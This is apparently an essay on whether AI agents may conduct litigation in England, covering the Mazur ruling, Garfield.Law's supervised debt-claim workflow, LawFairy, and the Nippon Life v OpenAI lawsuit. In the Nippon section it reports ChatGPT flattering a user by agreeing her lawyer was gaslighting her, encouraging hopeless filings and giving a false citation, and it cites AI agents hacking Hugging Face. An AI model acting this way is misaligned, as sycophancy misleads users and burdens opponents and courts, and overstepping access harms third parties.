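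The argument against applying the ruling to AI agents is that it depends on past practice. Birss could infer that Parliament meant to preserve delegation to clerks because solicitors had delegated to them for more than a century, but in 2007 nobody was delegating litigation to AI agents. The Law Society similarly said that the Act's drafters clearly hadn't contemplated such a use of AI.

The Act also lets regulators make rules for the employees of authorised people. A regulator can impose conditions on a clerk's employment, as the SRA did with Middleton, but it can't do this with an AI agent, which isn't employed. Birss described staff as acting "for and on behalf of" the solicitor. If that requires an agent in the legal sense, software may not qualify.

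For routine claims, the argument for allowing solicitors to use AI agents seems stronger. Parliament didn't mention AI for historical reasons, but the Act restricts who may carry on litigation and doesn't list the tools they may use. The regulator can also put its conditions on the solicitor or the firm instead of the software. The harder problem is whether the solicitor controls the work. A solicitor who sets the criteria for suing, limits the agent to undisputed debts and stops it when something looks wrong is directing the work. But a solicitor may have little more than formal authority if they let the agent choose whom to sue and how to respond to a defence, and only look at monthly totals.

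An agent's speed makes this more difficult. Suppose a clerk issues 20 claims a week, or about 1,000 a year, and an agent can issue 1,000 in a week. While the solicitor is on a week's holiday, the agent could issue as many claims unsupervised as the clerk would in a year. A court might reasonably consider how many claims went out between checks, as well as how long the solicitor was away. A firm could prepare by making the agent stop after, say, 50 claims until the solicitor has reviewed a sample.

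Sampling might not be enough for AI. In an August lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), one of the three judges in *Mazur*, said that a human must check any AI work product before it is used in the legal process. If that became a legal rule, an agent would have less freedom than a clerk doing routine work. But a lecture isn't a ruling, and the guidance he quoted in support was written for judges.

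He also predicted that a judge who had to consider 1,000 machine recommendations would end up approving them under time pressure. A solicitor with 1,000 claims to approve would face the same pressure, and could learn more by reading 60 of them properly. Even if all 60 were correct, about 50 of the 1,000 could still be bad. That may be tolerable if defendants can easily get a mistake corrected, but not if the agent might miss the deadline for starting a valuable claim.

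It is also unclear who would commit the offence if the solicitor lost control of the agent. A court can ask whether a clerk took over responsibility, but for an agent it would have to look for a person or company behind the software, such as an unlicensed manager who ran it or a vendor that managed the cases. It might find that nobody had taken responsibility. The SRA could still discipline the solicitor for failing to supervise, so the public would have some protection even if the criminal law didn't apply.

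### Why people can't delegate their own cases

The Act lets people conduct their own litigation, but the right is personal. In *Gregory v Turner* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that they couldn't pass it to an unauthorised person, even through a power of attorney.

*Ndole Assets v Designer M&E Services* (2018) applied this to a company without a solicitor. CSD Legal, an unauthorised business, served the claim form for it. The Court of Appeal distinguished mechanical help, such as delivering an envelope, from taking responsibility for a formal step. It didn't want to make a lawbreaker of a postal worker who delivered a claim form, or to make the restriction meaningless by letting anyone conduct litigation as the litigant's "agent". CSD Legal had taken responsibility for service, so it couldn't lawfully serve the form.

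In *Baxter v Doble* (2023), a landlord hired a chartered legal executive and her company to help evict a tenant. Neither was authorised to conduct litigation. They filed the claim and arranged delivery of later documents, which the High Court found went beyond mechanical help. They avoided punishment for the offence because they had a defence of reasonable ignorance.

Birss said that neither decision limits what a solicitor can delegate. A solicitor's clerk can do far more than deliver envelopes because an authorised person remains responsible. When people represent themselves, no authorised person has that responsibility.

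Suppose a tenant asks a consumer AI agent to recover a £900 deposit. The agent can explain the law and write to the landlord, since neither is likely to be the conduct of litigation. If it then drafts a claim, and the tenant reads and submits it, the tenant is probably conducting their own case with the help of a tool. No court has ruled on what happens if the agent submits the claim itself.

The company that provides the software might commit the offence, though the software itself can't. A company that offers to run the whole case, and whose agent decides whom to sue, for how much and when, looks a lot like CSD Legal. It could reply that the tenant gave the order and that submitting a form is as mechanical as posting a letter. That reply is reasonable if the tenant approved the finished claim, but much weaker if the tenant only typed "get my deposit back". Terms of service that make the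 user responsible probably wouldn't settle the matter, because the court in *Ndole* looked at substance rather than form. If the tenant runs a free model on their own computer, it is hard to identify any third party who has taken over the case.

The tenant could also lose the claim or be unable to recover some costs. The first judge in *Mazur* thought that if Middleton had issued the claim, it had no legal effect and the court should strike it out. Higher courts didn't settle that point, but a tenant whose claim failed for this reason might have to start again and could miss the deadline. In *Agassi v Robinson* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that a taxpayer who won his case couldn't recover the cost of work his advisers weren't allowed to do.

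The same agent might therefore be able to issue a debt claim for a law firm that checks a sample of its work, but not for a tenant who asks it to. This restriction protects people from unregulated businesses that take over their cases and mishandle them, but it also makes help harder to get for people with small claims who can't afford a solicitor. Vos said that almost every litigant now consults AI before going to a lawyer, and that his colleagues find many AI-written pleadings from people without lawyers better than what they received before.

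A company can reduce its legal risk by having the agent show the user the claim before it is issued and let the user submit it. Some users will click without reading, as many of Anthropic's testers apparently did, but their right to conduct their own case doesn't depend on how carefully they read.

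## Garfield and Nippon Life: legal AI with and without a responsible firm

A company that sells AI legal help to the public can become a law firm and take on a law firm's duties, or it can offer a general chatbot and leave users responsible for what they file. Garfield.Law (Garfield) became a law firm in England in 2025. OpenAI took the second approach with ChatGPT, and an insurer in Illinois is suing the company over what one user filed.

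### One debt, from invoice to trial

Garfield recovers debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its founders are Philip Young, a former City of London litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young's brother-in-law is a plumber whose customers sometimes didn't pay. Hiring a lawyer to chase such debts rarely makes sense, because the winner of a small claim generally can't recover the full legal bill from the loser. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, Young put England's uncollected small debts at between £6 billion and more than £23 billion a year, depending on the survey.

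Suppose a customer owes a builder £4,500. The builder uploads the invoice, and the contract if there is one. Garfield checks that the deadline for suing hasn't passed and works out the interest. If the customer is a company, Garfield also looks it up at Companies House, the official register, to see whether it is solvent. The builder then chooses between a polite reminder for £2 and a formal letter before action for £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Garfield drafts the letter, the builder checks the facts, and Garfield sends it.

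Young says letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution 70% to 80% of the time, both at Garfield and at many other firms. If the builder's letter doesn't, Garfield drafts the court documents, the builder approves and pays for them, and Garfield submits them to the court through a data link. Young described the remaining paths on Garfield AI's podcast.

| Stage | Garfield | Client | Other people |
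|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Extracts the facts and checks the claim | Supplies documents and corrects mistakes | None |
| Letter | Drafts and sends it | Chooses the type and approves the text | Solicitor checks it |
| Claim | Drafts the documents and submits them | Approves and pays | Solicitor checks them |
| Debtor doesn't reply | Prepares an application for judgment by default | Approves it | Solicitor checks it; court decides |
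| Debtor admits the debt | Helps with requests for more time | Decides what to accept | Solicitor checks the documents |
| Debtor defends | Drafts a response and prepares for mediation and trial | Approves documents and attends the mediation | Solicitor checks the documents |
| Trial | Supplies the bundle of documents and an outline argument | Gives evidence, and may present the case | Barrister may present the case; judge decides |

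The court's rules fix most of this order, and the client decides whenever there is more than one option, so Garfield chooses few actions itself. It is closer to a fixed workflow in which AI models do the reading and writing.

### What the regulator required

The SRA spent eight months examining the firm. It barred Garfield from proposing case law and from taking any step the client hasn't approved. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must carry insurance, and the SRA required closer oversight of claims during the launch.

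The ban on case law prevents the kind of error that lost *Flycatcher*. It is a small drawback in an ordinary debt claim, which usually depends on who agreed to what and who has paid. It would be a bigger drawback if the debtor raised a real legal defence, since Garfield couldn't suggest a precedent in reply.

The founders also limited what the models can do. Conventional software, which Young describes as a version of his own experience, determines which steps are possible. It enforces the £10,000 limit and the deadline for suing, so a language model never has to judge whether a claim meets them. The models extract details from the client's documents, and Garfield shows the client how it interpreted them. For example, it might explain that it found a company number on an invoice and took it to be the client's. The team also tests the system with AI models that play customers, including some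 who are not owed a valid debt.

### From every document to a sample

Young at first checked every document before it went out, and planned to move later to "risk-based sampling", according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*. He couldn't go on checking everything at Garfield's prices. One English firm charges £225 an hour for a trainee solicitor, and at that rate the £7.50 Garfield charges for a letter would cover two minutes of checking.

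Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reported that a solicitor was still checking each document in autumn 2025. Young said that if there were too many documents for him to read, he would recruit more solicitors, and that he would add automated checks. The Court of Appeal has since accepted sampling for some routine litigation work done by staff. That helps his plan, though the court didn't consider software.

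Sampling makes most sense for the letters, which are numerous and fairly easy to correct. Young cites official figures showing that only 2% to 5% of cases are defended. At that rate, at most 30 of Garfield's first 600 claims would be defended, so a solicitor could read every document in those cases and sample the rest. Undefended claims need some attention too, because a court can enter judgment against a debtor who never saw the papers.

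### The win at Wandsworth

Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, used Garfield to claim £7,000 from a hospitality business. The trial took place at Wandsworth County Court on May 14, 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*. The judge ruled later, and Law Gazette dates the award to June.

According to One Essex Court, the chambers of Taquidir's barrister, the two sides disagreed about whether they had reached an oral agreement at a bar in Kensington some years earlier, and on what terms. The business hired solicitors and brought a counterclaim. Garfield prepared the claim, the response to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, according to Slaughter and May's *first court case win for ai powered law firm*. Garfield then instructed Dominic Li, a junior barrister, for the three-hour hearing. Taquidir won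 the full sum and defeated the counterclaim.

The case shows that Garfield can take a disputed claim to trial against a business with lawyers, and prepare it well enough for a barrister to win. Li called the documents "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". He also called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise", and the cross-examination may well have decided the result, since the dispute was over what two people said in a bar. The judgment is unpublished and the judge didn't comment on Garfield's role, so outsiders can't tell how much its documents helped.

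We can also infer almost nothing from a single win about how often Garfield's clients win at trial. With 95% confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5%. The firm's other figures, more than 600 claims started and £500,000 recovered, work out to about £830 per claim. They don't show how many claims failed or how many debtors paid money they didn't owe.

Taquidir paid about £400 in Garfield fees, but readers commenting on Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* doubted that this could have covered the barrister. Legal Cheek also reported that no lawyer had handled the work before trial. That is hard to reconcile with Young's account of a solicitor checking each document, unless checking doesn't count as handling or the firm was by then checking only a sample.

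The four witness statements are the part of Garfield's work most likely to cause trouble. If courts applied the Civil Justice Council's proposed declaration on witness evidence to small claims, Garfield could still record and organise what a witness remembers, but it couldn't change "I think we agreed" to "we agreed". That change could decide a case like Taquidir's.

### LawFairy's fixed rules

The SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. LawFairy opened on April 2 and assesses eligibility for more than 55 British immigration and nationality routes, according to LawFairy (2026). Its designers have written the law into fixed decision paths. A user's answers lead to a result that can be traced back through each rule, as Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains. Generative AI provides the interface but doesn't decide the legal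 outcome, Law Gazette reports.

LawFairy's system applies only the visa requirements written into its rules, and the same answers always produce the same result. That suits questions such as whether a salary is above a threshold better than questions of judgement, such as whether an applicant for citizenship is of good character. A wrong or outdated rule would mislead every user it applied to, as the unchanged lease template did in the SRA's example of the six paralegals.

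### How a settled claim came back to court

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. No court has tested most of its allegations.

Graciela Dela Torre received disability payments from Nippon for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow until November 2021. She sued when the payments stopped and settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case permanently.

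A year later, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case. He replied that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The motion argued that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

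The judge refused to reopen the case in February 2025, writing that the plaintiff's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then the plaintiff had started a second case against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. The complaint lists 30 more filings in the first case after the motion to reopen. For the second case, it lists 44 motions and other requests, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof, though one document appears on both lists.

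One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* at a page where no such case appears. When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about the case, it gave the same false citation and year. Nippon also points to matching layouts and icons, including scales of justice. This is good evidence that Dela Torre used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show which arguments came from her and which from the software.

### The law Nippon used, and the one it left out

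Nippon makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with the settlement by inducing Dela Torre to break it.
- OpenAI helped her abuse the court process to harass Nippon.
- OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence.

Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and a court order permanently barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. A ban could affect far more people than the damages would, because the Illinois Supreme Court has defined legal practice to include "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law. In England, giving legal advice doesn't require a licence.

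American states haven't always restricted legal work so tightly. Kalish (2026) writes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that an 1842 New Hampshire law let every citizen over 21 practise, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the right to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in *Robb v. Smith* (1841) its Supreme Court rejected a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court saw the restriction as protecting the litigant from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

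Nippon relies on the law behind that decision, the Attorney Act (705 ILCS 205/1), which says no person may practise law without a licence. It leaves out the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which bars companies from providing legal services to customers. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit. Relying on the Attorney Act makes it easier to be distracted by whether ChatGPT is a "person", when the defendants are companies.

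The licensing law's protective purpose also fits this case poorly, because Dela Torre, who received the advice, isn't the one suing. She has described ChatGPT as a tool for people like her. Nippon's real grievance is the cost of answering her, which the rules on abusive filings address more directly than a licensing law does.

### OpenAI's answer

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice. It also argues that software which predicts the next word can't have the knowledge or intent needed to induce a breach of contract. Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT's legal work while denying that it can give legal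 advice.

The two positions are less contradictory than they look, since a legal textbook is also useful and has no intentions. But calling ChatGPT a tool leaves open whether Dela Torre or OpenAI was using it. If Dela Torre was using it, as she would a word processor, she alone is responsible for what she filed. If OpenAI was using it to serve her, ChatGPT's answers may count as OpenAI's own, much as the tribunal treated the chatbot's answers as Air Canada's. ChatGPT supplied legal arguments for her particular case, which goes well beyond what a word processor or a textbook does.

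Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its product and trained it to behave as it did. It alleges that OpenAI knew about the settlement because it monitors chats. It also cites a report in which OpenAI described AI agents that hacked into the company Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on a goal. That report is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew about one woman's settlement.

The interference claim looks weak for another reason. Dela Torre told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case before she showed ChatGPT his reply. The complaint itself describes the software as having "encouraged and reinforced" that desire. The licensing claim doesn't depend on who had the idea first, so it may be harder for OpenAI to defeat.

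According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its usage policy on October 29, 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice, about nine months after the motion to reopen. Nippon treats the delay as evidence of complicity. A policy also restricts use less than a limit in software does. Garfield, for example, rejects other kinds of claims when customers try to bring them.

The case was still pending on October 9, 2026.

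### Is it better than having no lawyer?

Many people can't get help from a lawyer, although licensing laws assume they can. In England and Wales, at least one side has no lawyer in 80% of private family cases, and 60% to 70% of tenants have none at hearings where they could lose their homes, according to the City of London Solicitors' Company's *Masters Lecture 2026* (2026). For people without a lawyer, the alternative to an imperfect chatbot is a search engine, an overstretched charity or no help at all.

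*The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to bring a successful claim against the energy company SSE, which had tried to charge him over a defunct meter. The order Nippon wants could take similar help away from people in Illinois with good claims.

Dela Torre, however, is a poor example of someone with no alternative, because she had a lawyer, whose answer the court later confirmed. According to the complaint, ChatGPT persuaded her to distrust him. Long told the American Arbitration Association that language models are far more prone to people-pleasing than the average human. This tendency is more harmful in a legal adviser, which can encourage someone to pursue a hopeless case for a year, than in a shop agent, which gives away discounts.

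Other people pay for much of that. Nippon's $300,000 works out at about $3,400 for each of the roughly 88 filings it counts, and the court had to deal with them too, while drafting another motion cost Dela Torre very little. A commenter on Legal Cheek's article described the same imbalance, saying their start-up had used ChatGPT to wear down a rival that accused it of copying. The start-up spent 12 to 24 hours on the dispute, and the rival spent thousands of pounds on legal fees. The story is anonymous and may be untrue. The start-up may also have been in the right, but the tactic would work just as well for someone in the wrong.

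Garfield can also create work and expense for opponents. Some customers have begun working through unpaid invoices from the past six years. Young argues that defendants benefit from receiving properly presented claims instead of muddled ones, which is true if the debt is real. But someone who gets a mistaken demand has to answer it, and they generally can't recover their lawyer's full fees even if they win in court. Garfield's checks and its charge for each stage discourage some bad claims, and anyone who receives one can complain to a regulator about an identifiable solicitor.

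Courts can deal with people like Dela Torre without banning legal chatbots, by penalising frivolous filings or requiring persistent litigants to ask permission before filing more. These measures take effect only after some damage is done, but they let the student and the tenant keep getting help from chatbots. Making OpenAI pay part of the cost when its product encourages a plainly hopeless case would give the company a reason to improve it, though courts would have to decide what counts as encouragement.

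Licensing more firms like Garfield would help with routine claims, but American companies have little opportunity to follow its example. In August 2025 Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, said she knew of no US jurisdiction ready to approve such a service. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, says no other country currently mirrors the SRA's approach. ChatGPT therefore probably had no way to obtain the licence that Nippon is suing OpenAI for lacking.

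Some people need to know whether they have a case before they need a document. The Law Society has proposed a single AI-backed entry point to civil justice, modelled on NHS 111, the health service's advice line. It would help people understand their problem and direct them to suitable help, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for “one-stop shop” AI platform for civil justice*. There is less reason for such a service to prolong the conversation than for a chatbot designed to keep users engaged, and it could tell people when to stop.

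### What a client's approval is worth

Dela Torre filed the documents herself, so she approved all of them. A rule requiring the client's consent before the software acts would have changed nothing in her case. She lacked an adviser she trusted who would refuse to draft the next motion.

Garfield's clients are in a better position because most of what they approve is factual. The builder knows when he finished the job, what he charged and whether the customer has paid. He is therefore more likely than a solicitor to notice a wrong date, but much less likely to notice that the document leaves out something the judge will need.

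The Channel 4 programme *Dispatches* had Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepare a claim for a builder owed £4,500. Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120 including tax. The trainee took four hours, which cost £1,080. The trainee's supervisor compared the documents without knowing who had written which, and chose the trainee's because they contained more information. She thought a judge "would have to ask quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The builder said he would choose the AI because of the price.

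The builder may well have been right. The trainee's version cost £960 more, which was worth paying only if it raised his chance of recovering the £4,500 by at least about 21 percentage points, ignoring any costs he could recover. A small claims judge can also ask about missing facts at the hearing. But the builder was judging the price, and it took a solicitor to notice what was missing. We can't tell from one televised comparison how often this happens.

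The gap will matter more if Garfield moves to checking only a sample of claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 claims include 30 with a wrong fact and 30 that leave out something the law requires. Clients spot 24 of the wrong facts but only three of the omissions. If a solicitor reads every claim and catches nine in ten of the remaining omissions, about three get through. If the solicitor reads only one claim in ten, about 25 get through, even though clients check just as carefully.

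Garfield could make approval more useful by asking clients to confirm facts separately, such as the date of the agreement and the amount already paid, which it already does in part. It could also ask whether the customer has ever complained about the work, since a counterclaim could cost the client more than the debt. Solicitors would then concentrate on the legal content and unusual claims.

The builder also takes on responsibility when he approves the claim, because it must carry a statement of truth. It is reasonable to hold him to the date he confirmed. But if the claim fails because it omitted a legal requirement, the firm shouldn't be able to excuse itself by pointing out that he clicked "approve". Under the SRA's conditions, its solicitors remain responsible. A ChatGPT user who files the same defective claim has no solicitor to hold responsible. He would have to sue OpenAI, and no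 court has yet shown how such a case could be won.
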